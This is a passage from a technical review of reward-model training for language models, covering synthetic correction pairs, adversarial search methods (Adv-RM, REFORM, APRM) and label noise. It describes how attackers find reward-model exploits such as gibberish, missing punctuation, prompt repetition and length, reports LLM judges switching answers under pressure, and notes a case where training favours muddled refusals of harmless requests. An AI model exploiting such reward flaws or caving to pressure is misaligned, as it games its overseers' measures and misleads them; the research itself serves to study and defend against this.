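Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models for writing on human corrections. Their dataset, LAMP, contains 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by trained writers, who made about eight edits per paragraph. In a passage about waiting in a car during a storm, for example, the editor cut a line about rain "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". The passage's quality score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 10.

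A person had edited every chosen paragraph, so a reward model could do well in training by detecting human writing instead of good writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results include a useful control for this, a commercial detector called Pangram that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, not how good the text is. The table compares its accuracy with that of two reward models trained on 1,000 of the LAMP pairs. One is a ModernBERT model also trained on the quality scores, and the other is a much larger Llama model also trained on written explanations of the preferences.

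| Test | What it compares | ModernBERT | Llama 3.1 70B | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Noted authors with language models | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | Mostly two machine-written stories | 80.6 | 80.5 | 72.6 |
| LAMP test set | Machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 74.9 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Noted authors with writing students | 67.3 | 43.0 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | Two machine-written texts, judged by a crowd | 51.0 | 52.8 | 48.4 |

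Synthetic Mirror is a weak test of quality, since a detector gets a perfect score on it. Style Mimic is more informative because people wrote both texts. The ModernBERT model ranked 67.3% of its pairs correctly, so it must have learned something besides the signs of human editing. The Llama model, trained on corrections from the same experts, did no better than chance on those pairs. It beat the detector on LAMP's own test, so it had learned more than authorship, but what it learned about quality did not carry over to comparing two human writers.

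Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran an experiment without human-written text, so human authorship could not have influenced the choices. They trained language models to imitate the experts' edits and generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text, with 1 as the best rank. The edited version that the ModernBERT reward model scored highest had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for a random edited version and 2.26 for the draft. The model's scores matched the writers' rankings in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point.

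The researchers also applied the experts' edits to test paragraphs one by one. The median score rose by 0.2 points with each edit, although the model had trained only on paragraphs with all the edits or none. A good measure of quality would behave this way, but so would a detector of human phrasing, because each edit adds some human phrasing.

### Corrections compared with injected faults

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, made pairs by improving weak responses and by damaging good ones, so the two methods can be roughly compared. Their reward models score a tutor's reply to a student who has made a mistake. When one student answered 99 for 6 × 9 + 2, annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" to a reply that explained the order of operations.

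The replies were written by human tutors and several language models and came from an existing collection. Claude Sonnet 4 improved one aspect of each weak reply, giving 833 pairs per aspect, and worsened one aspect of each good reply, giving 578. Two annotators checked samples of the full synthetic dataset and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels. When three leading models chose between existing replies, they agreed with people at most 66% of the time, although many of those pairs were close. As with Crome, making a known change gave more reliable labels than judging two unfamiliar responses.

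Petukhova and Kochmar then trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 2,979 ordinary pairs plus one set of edits at a time. When trained on the ordinary pairs alone, the model matched 68% of 414 human comparisons. The table shows its accuracy for the three aspects that have results in both directions.

| Aspect edited | Weak replies improved | Good replies worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the student's misunderstanding | 74% | 71% |
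| Clarity and coherence | 69% | 73% |
| Guiding the student step by step | 69% | 71% |

Neither correcting replies nor injecting faults does better throughout, and the averages are within a point of each other. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences could easily be chance. The sets also differ in size and start from different replies. The results give no reason to think that corrections are more useful than injected faults in this task. However, the weak replies came from many writers, not from one policy that the reward model would go on to train, so the experiment can't test the main advantage of correcting a policy's own mistakes.

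Pairs in which Claude edited the tutor's response to identify and locate the mistake also brought accuracy to 74%. Petukhova and Kochmar report that both 74% results are significantly better than the ordinary pairs alone, and well above the 64% of a general reward model with eight billion parameters. But these are the best of 14 combinations they tried on the same 414 comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for that many attempts. The gain also almost disappeared in two larger models, which scored 68–70% with these edits and 69% without them.

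### When the reward model learns the corrector's style

One of CLAIR's published examples shows the main hazard of correction. A user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is. At one point, Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two, an error that changing one digit would fix.

GPT-4-turbo corrects the number but also rewrites most of the answer, which grows from about 140 words to about 170. The new version mentions "Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital", calls the example "notably pertinent" and drops Llama's closing question to the user. A reward model could rank this pair correctly using the number, the extra length or the grander language.

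If the corrector writes the chosen response in every pair, its style always predicts the winner, so the reward model can learn to reward that style. This is the reverse of the editor artefact from OffsetBias. A policy trained against such a reward model will imitate the corrector's style whether or not its answers are correct.

Suppose a reward model gives correctness a weight of 0.5 and the corrector's style a weight of 0. The policy's wrong answer has neither feature, and the corrected answer has both. One training step with a step size of 1 raises both weights by 0.38. Before the step, a correct answer in the policy's own style scored 0.5 points more than a wrong answer in the corrector's style. The difference is still 0.5 after the step, and more pairs of this kind will never widen the gap because they raise both weights equally.

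The full tutoring dataset has a milder form of this imbalance. Excluding one mixed group, Claude wrote only the chosen reply in 4,186 pairs and only the rejected reply in 2,890, so a reward model that always preferred Claude's text would rank 59% of these pairs correctly. The human test would probably not reveal this preference, because it uses replies from the original collection and none of Claude's rewrites. Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that using a single editor may have introduced a bias towards its style.

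### Keeping the style out

Several remedies change which response in the pair has the corrector's style, or how much of that style is present. The table shows how one more training step would change the example model after its first correction, when its weights are 0.88 for correctness and 0.38 for style.

| Next pair | Change in correctness weight | Change in style weight |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary correction | +0.22 | +0.22 |
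| Corrector rewrites both responses | +0.29 | 0 |
| Sound answer and its restyled version, labelled a tie | 0 | −0.09 |
| Correction with a fifth as much of the corrector's style | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Corrector damages a sound answer | +0.38 | −0.38 |

*Rewriting both sides* means that the corrector also rephrases the flawed response but leaves the fault in place. Both responses then have the corrector's style, much as both of RATE's rewrites have the same side changes. But the rejected response is no longer in the policy's own words, which partly defeats the purpose of using real mistakes. The corrector may also fix the fault, so the developer has to check that it is still there.

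Some pairs in the tutoring study incidentally test the effect of authorship, because Claude wrote both replies, improving all four aspects in one and a single aspect in the other. Adding sets of these pairs to the ordinary pairs gave accuracies of 67% to 72%, averaging 69%, compared with 68% without them. Removing the difference in authorship did not by itself make the pairs useful. But both replies were improved versions, so there may have been little left to learn from comparing them.

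*Equal-quality rewrites* serve as controls. The corrector restyles a sound response without changing its substance, and the pair is labeled a tie. In the example, one tie removes about a quarter of the style weight that the first correction added. If the developer alternates corrections and ties from the start, the style weight is 0.44 after four rounds, compared with 0.87 without ties, and then slowly falls. Ties therefore help more when they are spread throughout training than when they are added all at once at the end. But if the corrector makes clumsy text clearer, the response has improved, and a tie is the wrong label.

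*Damaging sound responses* with the same corrector cancels the style weight exactly in this example, because the style now appears on the rejected side. Crome gets the same protection by editing in both directions. The weight cancels less completely if the corrector writes differently in its two roles, for example by adding flourishes when it improves a response and plain errors when it damages one.

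*Limits on edit distance* reduce how much new style each correction adds. A simple cap on changed characters would reject the Paris revision and accept the one-digit repair. It would also reject a correction that supplies a missing step in a proof, so the remaining pairs would mostly concern small, local faults. A better limit compares the changes with the list of faults and rejects any change outside the marked passages.

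Some correctors are designed to limit how much they change. The editing models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained output a span of text and its replacement, and a program swaps one for the other, so the rest of the paragraph stays identical. *Stream Aligner* can copy whole sentences, but it rewrites an entire sentence to fix one wrong word. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest designing the corrector so that it doesn't make responses longer.

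*Varied correctors* make each one's habits a weaker clue to which response was chosen. If four correctors share the work equally, each one's personal style appears in only a quarter of the chosen responses, though a habit common to all four still appears in every one. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models from different families shared many of the same writing faults, so four different language models may offer less variety than expected. A mixture of people and models should do better. Petukhova and Kochmar propose using several models or adding human editors, but they did not try either.

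Wu, Hu and colleagues' design for completeness avoids the problem more thoroughly than any of these, because it uses corrections only to help rank the policy's own answers. It works when a program can measure how close an answer is to the correction, as it can with a list of source sentences. Tone or clarity would be much harder to measure this way.

### Faults the corrector cannot see

If neither the critic nor the corrector detects a fault, a careful repair leaves it in both responses, so the reward model learns nothing about it from the pair. Adding thousands of similar pairs won't fix this.

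Critiques often miss important faults. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that when models picked the better response, their reasons were unsound 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised judge. In one example, a judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers one for its structure, while a human critic points out historical errors in the other. A corrector that followed the judge's critique would reorganise the inaccurate account but keep its errors, and the resulting pair would teach the reward model about structure rather than accuracy.

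Another model can check the critiques, but the more reliable way of doing so requires an existing human critique of the same response. On 49 examples, Gemini's direct verdict on whether a critique was sound matched the human label 73% of the time. When Gemini instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92%.

A false alarm does more damage than a missed fault. If the critic calls a true statement false and the corrector follows the critique, the corrector replaces the statement with an error, and the pair labels the error as better. In the example with a correctness weight of 0.5, a genuine repair raises that weight by 0.38, but a false one lowers it by 0.62, because the reward model had ranked the two answers correctly and the label reverses that ranking. Strict editing rules don't prevent this, since the corrector is making the change the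 critique called for. For code and mathematics, a developer can run tests or compare final answers before accepting a repair. For factual claims, the developer needs to check the repair against a source other than the model that wrote the critique.

Human correctors have limits too. In the question-answering study, pairs of annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. In writing, the corrector's skill limits what a reward model can learn from the pairs. LAMP's editors were students on postgraduate writing programmes, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a reward model trained on their edits had not fully learned to reward better human writing. Before using it to compare language models with celebrated authors, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning writers, each scored 10, and 80 published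 paragraphs by students, each scored 7.5.

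## Searching for bad responses that score well

Correctors can only repair faults that somebody notices, while adversarial search can find others by following the reward model's own scores. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers without any punctuation. No editor would think of writing such an answer, and few policies would produce one before training, so neither editing nor correction would yield a pair that covers the error.

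The hard part of finding bad responses that score well is telling them apart from good responses, which should also score well. The developer can't use the reward model's score to do this, because the search is testing that score, so every search method needs another source of labels.

### How Adv-RM trains an attacker

Bukharin and colleagues take the label from a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy, which learns to write responses that the target reward model scores high and the second one scores low. Write R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversarial policy's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

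R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)  if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C  otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary policy's responses to the same prompt. A response that scores below the threshold is not useful as an attack, because R₁ already scores it low. The constant C should be chosen so that such a response gets a lower reward than any response above the threshold.

The experiments set the weight λ to 8, 10 or 12. If λ were 1, the policy could earn a high reward from a good response that both models score well, as long as R₁ was much higher than R₂. With a large λ, a low R₂ raises the reward far more than a few extra points of R₁ do.

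Training produces some responses that fail as attacks, so Adv-RM keeps a response only if R₁ is above T(x) and the z-score of R₁ − λR₂ is above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the response's R₁ − λR₂ exceeds the average for the ordinary policy's responses.

The table applies the filter to three invented answers to a question about boiling an egg. It assumes that λ is 10, that T(x) is 0, and that R₁ − 10R₂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 9.2 over ordinary responses. (That is the standard deviation when the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8.)

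| Invented response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear, correct answer | 1.2 | 1.0 | −8.8 | −1.0 | Dropped, because the second model also scores it high |
| A correct opening, then a block of random characters | 0.8 | −2.5 | 25.8 | 2.8 | Kept |
| Nothing but random characters | −0.4 | −3.0 | 29.6 | 3.2 | Dropped, because the target already scores it low |

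With λ this large, the z-score depends almost entirely on R₂. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of ordinary responses have a z-score above 1.96. The filter therefore keeps responses that score above average on the target but in about the bottom 2.5% on the second model.

The formula in the main text subtracts C, but the appendix sets C to −25, so the formula would add 25 to the reward. The random characters in the last row would then earn 24.6, almost as much as the successful attack. An ordinary answer just below the threshold would earn about 25, far more than the clear, correct answer above it. A policy trained this way would learn to score slightly below average, but the method needs responses that score well. The experiments must have imposed a penalty of 25, which requires C to be +25 in the printed formula.

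Each adversarial response that passes the filter becomes the rejected response of a new pair. The chosen response comes from the ordinary policy and must have an above-average R₁. Bukharin and colleagues state that the rejected response always has the higher R₁, but the conditions printed in the paper don't guarantee this. A chosen response with an R₁ of 1.2 and a rejected one with an R₁ of 0.8 would satisfy them all, and the target would already rank that pair correctly.

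### How often the attacks succeed

An attack succeeds if the target scores the adversarial response above an ordinary one but a more trusted judge ranks it below. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM with a known gold reward, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They relabelled a preference dataset with this model, then trained two smaller reward models on the relabelled data, changing only the order of the data. Their stricter test required a response to score above average with the target reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold reward. Adv-RM passed this test in 92.9% of attempts on training prompts and 100% on test prompts.

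Older methods did much worse. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms until a classifier's output changes, never passed the strict test. A policy trained against the target for three times as long as was useful passed in less than 3% of attempts, because most of its responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting.

In an ablation, the strict success rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% without the unequal weights and zero without the threshold. The last result makes sense because, without the threshold, a policy can earn its whole reward by writing text that both models score badly.

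The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They used the 70B Nemotron model as the second reward model when attacking the other two, and a private NVIDIA model when attacking the 70B. The table shows the flaw that the search found in each target and the attack success rate according to three kinds of judge.

| Target | Flaw found | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
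|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Rewards repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Rewards gibberish in the middle of long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Rewards text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

According to the human raters, neither of the older methods succeeded more than 24% of the time on any target. The four raters did not know which method had produced each pair. They rated 50 pairs per method, so the human figures have standard errors of about five points.

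That is far too small to explain the gap between 83% and 24% for the 70B model. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too, and it seems easy for a judge to miss a patch of gibberish inside a long, fluent answer. Zhang and colleagues found more extreme gibberish in their string search, with no fluent text around it. A developer who used Llama 405B to check the pairs for this target would throw away most of the sound ones.

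The attacks also transferred poorly between reward models. Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, even though the same company made both. Adversarial pairs made for one reward model are therefore a poor substitute for running the search on another.

### What the Adv-RM pairs changed

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, added the resulting adversarial pairs to the data and trained again.

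Policies trained against the resulting reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Re-pairing responses with other prompts, as *RRM* does, also worked well but was less stable. In the experiment with a known gold reward, a policy's peak score was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that quality no longer fell as training continued.

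On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Chat-Hard gained 2.9 points and reasoning 1.3, while ordinary chat lost 1.1 and safety 0.3. This is weak evidence of a better reward model, because the researchers had also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint to keep. The scores do suggest that the adversarial pairs did little damage elsewhere.

Policy performance was best with around 1,000 pairs and fell when the researchers added more. They suspect overfitting, since the attacks on any one target are very similar. For example, a reward model probably learns all it can about missing punctuation from a thousand examples.

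After two rounds, the attack no longer worked on the reward model. A policy in training searches differently, though, and may still find errors that the attack missed.

Adv-RM triples the GPU time needed for training. Conventional RLHF took 224 hours on A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM took 672, because each of its two rounds adds 192 hours to train an attacker and 32 to retrain the reward model. Those figures don't include training the second reward model, so a developer who doesn't already have one should expect to use more.

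### How REFORM steers the writing of a response

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search without a second reward model. Their method, REFORM, looks for errors in both directions: good responses that the reward model scores low and bad ones that it scores high. A useful example must meet two conditions:

- it clearly belongs to a known class, either good or bad;
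- the reward model scores it as if it belonged to the other class.

To meet the first condition, REFORM chooses who writes the response. A policy trained on the preference data writes the good responses, and a policy trained on the same data with its labels swapped writes the bad ones. To meet the second, it uses the reward model to steer the writing, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

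1. Take the prompt and the response so far, and find the policy's five most likely next tokens.
2. Add each token in turn and score the five unfinished responses with the reward model.
3. Pick a token that is likely under the policy and moves the score the wrong way, which means down for a good response and up for a bad one.
4. Repeat until the response is complete.

The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its score for an unfinished response only roughly predicts the final score. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this because scoring every possible ending would take far too long.

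### The sign in Equation 6

Step 3 needs a formula that balances the score against the token's likelihood. For good responses, Equation 6 in the 2025 paper picks the token that minimises

r + α log π

where r is the score of the unfinished response, π is the policy's probability for the token, and α sets how much likelihood matters. The aim is to keep the text fluent, but the formula does the reverse. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so an unlikely token makes the sum smaller and more attractive.

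If two tokens both give a score of 1.0, but one has a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.05, then with α = 0.5 the formula gives 0.95 for the likely token and −0.50 for the unlikely one. It picks the unlikely token because that value is lower. With a minus sign before α, the values become 1.05 and 2.50, and it picks the likely token.

Pathmanathan and Huang print the minus sign in a workshop version of the paper. The code in the 2025 paper matches that version, because it reverses the sign of the reward scores and then adds the policy's token probabilities, which favours likely tokens. The equation for bad responses, which maximises r + α log π, is correct as printed.

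The code also departs from both versions of the equation by adding probabilities instead of their logarithms, omitting α, and drawing the next token at random from the combined result instead of taking the best one. This makes unlikely tokens surprisingly common. Suppose the policy gives the right ending of a half-written word a probability of 0.96 and four wrong endings 0.01 each, and the reward model scores all five alike. The code converts numbers into probabilities three times. If each conversion uses the usual softmax function at the stated temperature of 0.6, the right ending has only a 34% chance of being drawn. That may be why the published examples contain words such as "rabbbiath" and "repleaos".

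### The pairs REFORM starts from and the pairs it keeps

REFORM attacks only the 5% of pairs in the dataset with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, which are the pairs the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence. More training on those pairs would change the model very little, but Pathmanathan and Huang chose them because their earlier work had found that low-loss examples strongly influence what a reward model learns.

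For each of these pairs, the method generates one new good response and one new bad response. It keeps the good response only if it scores below the pair's rejected response, then pairs the two with the good response as chosen. It keeps the bad response only if it scores above the pair's chosen response, then pairs the two with the bad response as rejected. Every new pair therefore has a negative margin and a large effect on the weights, which Adv-RM's printed conditions do not ensure.

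The experiments used two datasets about helpfulness and safety, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless and PKU BeaverTails. The first grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and the second from 73,907 to 81,297. Both grew by 10%, which is two new pairs for every starting pair, so the filter appears to have removed nothing. Yet Pathmanathan and Huang report that the search often failed to find bad responses that scored high enough. Either they sampled again until each attempt succeeded, or the figures are from before filtering.

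The REFORM paper compares its search with random rewording and with prompts that ask a language model to change a named attribute. REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores, which the other methods mostly missed, but it had no such advantage in finding bad responses with high scores. Letting it choose among ten tokens instead of five uncovered more of these bad responses but made the text harder to read. The search also adapted to the reward model it targeted. It found failures that involved mixing languages in a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, but not in one built on Mistral 7B.

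### Four perturbation tests

To test the retrained models, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama 3 70B rewrite the better response of each test pair in four ways: making it wordy, capitalising harmful words, repeating them and misspelling them. They then measured how much each change lowered the reward model's accuracy. In the ACL version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that REFORM improved robustness by 35–45% on average and did better than re-pairing while adding far less data. The exception was capitalisation, on which the retrained models did slightly worse.

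Ordinary accuracy fell a little, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Helpful–Harmless and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set has 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs, respectively.

The four tests have a weakness, because they alter only the better response. A reward model that had started to reward wordiness or repetition would pass them easily. The paper's own examples suggest that this may have happened. The table gives the scores of three responses before and after the rewrite. (The paper heads its second column of scores "Rejected Reward", but the figures appear to be the retrained model's.)

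| Rewrite | Version | Original reward model | After REFORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | Plain | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| | Rewritten | −15.4 | 4.5 |
| Repeated harmful words | Plain | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| | Rewritten | −8.4 | 8.8 |
| Capitalised harmful words | Plain | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| | Rewritten | −0.3 | 1.5 |

The original model's scores drop sharply when the text becomes wordy or repetitive, which is clearly an error. The retrained model scores both rewrites above the plain versions, which is also an error, but it counts as a success in the test. The wordy rewrite mostly restates the user's question. Three examples are too few to show how common this is. A fair test would also include rewrites of the worse response, which should not score above the better one.

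The model had to be trained from scratch. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's internal representation raised accuracy only to 52.3%. The new data consists entirely of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so nothing in it reinforces what the model had right. Updating a trained model also worked less well than retraining in Moya and colleagues' experiments with ties.

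Pathmanathan and Huang then used the retrained reward models for best-of-16 sampling and to train policies with PPO and DPO. Gemini rated the resulting responses about as harmful as before or slightly less so, and they were just as readable.

### When the label is wrong

Adv-RM treats disagreement between two reward models as evidence that a response is bad. Earlier methods penalized such disagreement during policy training to steer the policy away from responses that an ensemble scored inconsistently. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement correlated with their gold reward. The correlation was close to zero (−0.05) among ordinary responses, but −0.70 among responses from the adversarial policy, where disagreement was much greater. Disagreement is therefore usable as a label only when it is extreme, which is why the filter requires such a high z-score.

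Even when the two models disagree sharply, the filter can select a good response if the second model is wrong. Suppose the answer to the egg question is "Seven minutes", which is correct but unusually short. The target scores it 0.9 and the second model, which overvalues detail, scores it −2.2. The z-score is 2.5, so the answer passes the filter and becomes a rejected response. Training on the new pair then gives the target the second model's bias.

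Human raters confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70B model and 79% of those on the 340B, so up to about a fifth of the pairs built from such attacks may have a wrong or doubtful label. Some of the unconfirmed pairs probably contain responses of similar quality and would be better labeled as ties.

Adv-RM also misses any error that the two models share. If a long wrong answer scores 1.5 with the target and 1.3 with the second model, R₁ − 10R₂ is −11.5, and the adversarial policy learns to avoid writing it. Two reward models trained on the same data in a different order will share most of the biases in that data, including any preference for length. The flaws that Adv-RM did find, such as rewarding gibberish and missing punctuation, are specific to particular models. A second model trained on different data by different people should expose more flaws.

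REFORM can find errors that every reward model shares, because it never compares reward models with each other. It assumes that a well-trained policy writes good responses and a badly trained one writes bad responses, even while the reward model is steering both away from what they would normally write. One published example shows how this assumption can fail. The prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The dataset's chosen response suggests glitter, and its rejected response suggests cat litter. REFORM's new "good" response is a rambling, misspelt refusal that accuses the user of asking for something harmful. The reward model scored it −3.6, which REFORM counts as an error, and the new pair labels it better than the cat litter response. A reader might well disagree with that label, and training on many such pairs would teach a reward model to favour muddled refusals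 of harmless requests.

Another problem is that a bad response may be worse than the chosen one only in a minor way. For a question about stealing personal data, both responses in the original pair explain how to do it. REFORM's new response does too, with more spelling mistakes, and the reward model scored it highest of the three. Labelling it worse than the original chosen response is defensible, but training on this pair teaches the reward model about spelling and nothing about refusing to help with a crime.

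The policy and the reward model also learn from the same preferences, so a mistake in the labels can affect both. The risk is greater with a shortcut that Pathmanathan and Huang allow, in which the reward model steers an untrained policy towards good responses, because the label then comes from the model being tested. They suggest having people label the new responses, which would remove the dependence on the policy, but they did not do this because of the cost.

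### Searching for wrong reasoning steps

In mathematics, a developer often has a correct solution to compare with, so the label doesn't have to come from another model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses such solutions to train a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution instead of the whole response. The method, APRM, uses two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One is a generator, which takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to turn it into a wrong step that looks right. The other is the process reward model, which decides whether the step is correct.

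| What the generator writes | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong step | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| A wrong step | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| A step that is still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| A step that is still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

Training alternates between the two models, five updates at a time. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps from the worked solutions. The other half are wrong steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it, so that the reward model doesn't forget old errors as it trains on new ones. Adv-RM, by contrast, finishes training an attacker before it retrains the reward model.

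Juneja and colleagues illustrate how the errors became subtler with a problem about a die whose faces are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The problem asks for the chance of a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every face. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the chance as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but gave them equal weight when averaging and got 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the right answer is 2/9.

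A program supplies the labels. It first checks that the new step is close to the original, meaning between half and twice its length and at an edit distance of at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares the algebra and the numbers, and looks for illegal operations, mismatched units and theorems used outside their conditions. As printed, the rule seems to require a step to fail every error check, which would exclude a simple arithmetic slip, so presumably one failure is enough. The published examples don't fit the closeness rule, since the later versions of the die step rewrite it almost completely.

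Comparing a step with a known solution can also produce a false label. If the worked solution goes from x = 3 to 2x = 6 and the generator writes x² = 9 instead, the new step is true, but a program that looks for a matching value would mark it wrong.

Juneja and colleagues had four language models solve problems with a process reward model checking each step. They report that APRM beat the strongest rival, ReST-MCTS, by 3.4 points on average, but several of the printed averages don't match the scores beside them. Recalculated from the individual scores, the lead is 2.3 points. It was largest on OlympiadBench, at 5.2 points, and was 3.1 on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam problems. On MATH500, whose problems come from the same collection as the training data, APRM lost by 0.9. They also report a 5.3-point gain on JEEBench, which is closer to the OlympiadBench figure.

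One of the faulty averages affects a conclusion. Juneja and colleagues argue that ReST-MCTS becomes less useful as the solver gets larger. They base this partly on a reported average of 72.6% with Gemma-3-27B, but the five scores in that row average 79.9%, which removes most of the apparent decline.

The gains were larger when the researchers trained a policy, Gemma-3-12B, using both the process reward model and a reward for a correct final answer. The table shows the policy's accuracy.

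| Training reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| With ReST-MCTS | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| With APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

These tests have known answers, so the improvement doesn't depend on another model's ratings. But the reward is the sum of the probabilities that the process reward model gives to each step, which leaves an obvious loophole because a solution with more steps can get a higher reward.

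A version of Adv-RM adapted to reasoning steps did poorly in the experiments. With Gemma-3-27B as the solver, it averaged 59.9%, compared with 81.8% for APRM and 76.2% for training on a fixed set of hard wrong steps. Juneja and colleagues had to change both the data and the type of reward model to adapt it, so this isn't a direct test of the original method. The result is still plausible, because two reward models that differ only in their random seed are likely to miss the same subtle mistakes, and a method that relies on their disagreement can't label those mistakes as errors.

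APRM can miss errors in which a solver applies a theorem without checking its conditions. It accepted one solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate in sign, and another that applied Jensen's inequality, which needs a concave function, to a function that is concave only up to √3. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator was too small to invent errors of this kind. The labelling program may be an equally important cause, because it is much harder to check automatically whether a theorem's conditions hold than whether two expressions are equal. If the program can't recognise such an error, the generator gets no reward for making it, and the reward model is never trained on an example.

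## Checking the pairs and mixing them into training

APRM's labelling program could not detect misapplied theorems, so its reward model never learned to penalise them. Mislabelling is only one of the faults a synthetic pair can have. The table lists five faults and the check most likely to catch each.

| Fault | What the reward model learns from it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The edit did not change quality | To prefer whatever small difference the edit made | A judge that may answer "equal" |
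| The edit changed something else as well | To reward or penalise the extra change | Word counts and a comparison of the two texts |
| The label is wrong | To prefer the error | Tests, known answers, or a judge unrelated to the editor |
| One side carries the editor's habits | To recognise the editor | A classifier that cannot see the prompt |
| The errors are unlike those of real policies | To catch mistakes that no policy makes | Accuracy on mistakes sampled from a policy |

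No single check covers all five. For example, a word count would have caught the empty table among Crome's edits, but it would miss any false statement of the right length.

The judge should also not be told which response is supposed to win. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had language models choose between two responses, then told them the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median rate of switching across 13 models was 91.4%, so a checking prompt that names the intended winner tests very little. Human checkers need to see both responses. Wu asked 50 annotators to justify their choices, and in 200 cases secretly showed them the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time.

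### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data after swapping the chosen and rejected labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs. Wu left the test labels unchanged.

| Labels swapped | Fall in test accuracy, in points | Test pairs ranked differently from before | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
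| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

Few developers would investigate a fall of 0.9 points, even though the ranking of one test pair in nine has changed. The damage shows much sooner in the margins. When Wu swapped labels, the average margin halved at about 16% swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and at about 33% for one with two billion.

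The Bradley–Terry loss explains the difference. If a fraction s of labels is wrong at random, the margin that minimizes the loss for an otherwise clear-cut pair is log((1 − s) / s). This margin is 2.2 when s is 10%, 0.85 when s is 30%, and zero when s is 50%. Noise below 50% shrinks the margin but doesn't change its sign, so accuracy holds up.

As the true signal weakened, the scores followed length more closely. The fall to 0.15 in the last row is misleading, because by then the scores had bunched together near zero. The rank correlation between score and length was at its highest there, at 0.39, so the model trained on pure noise was roughly scoring responses by their length.

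In best-of-64 sampling, the benefit of choosing by score disappeared at 50% swapped labels, yet the corrupted model's own scores went on rising with the number of samples. (The gold reward here was the model trained on unswapped labels, so the test measures agreement with that model, not with people.)

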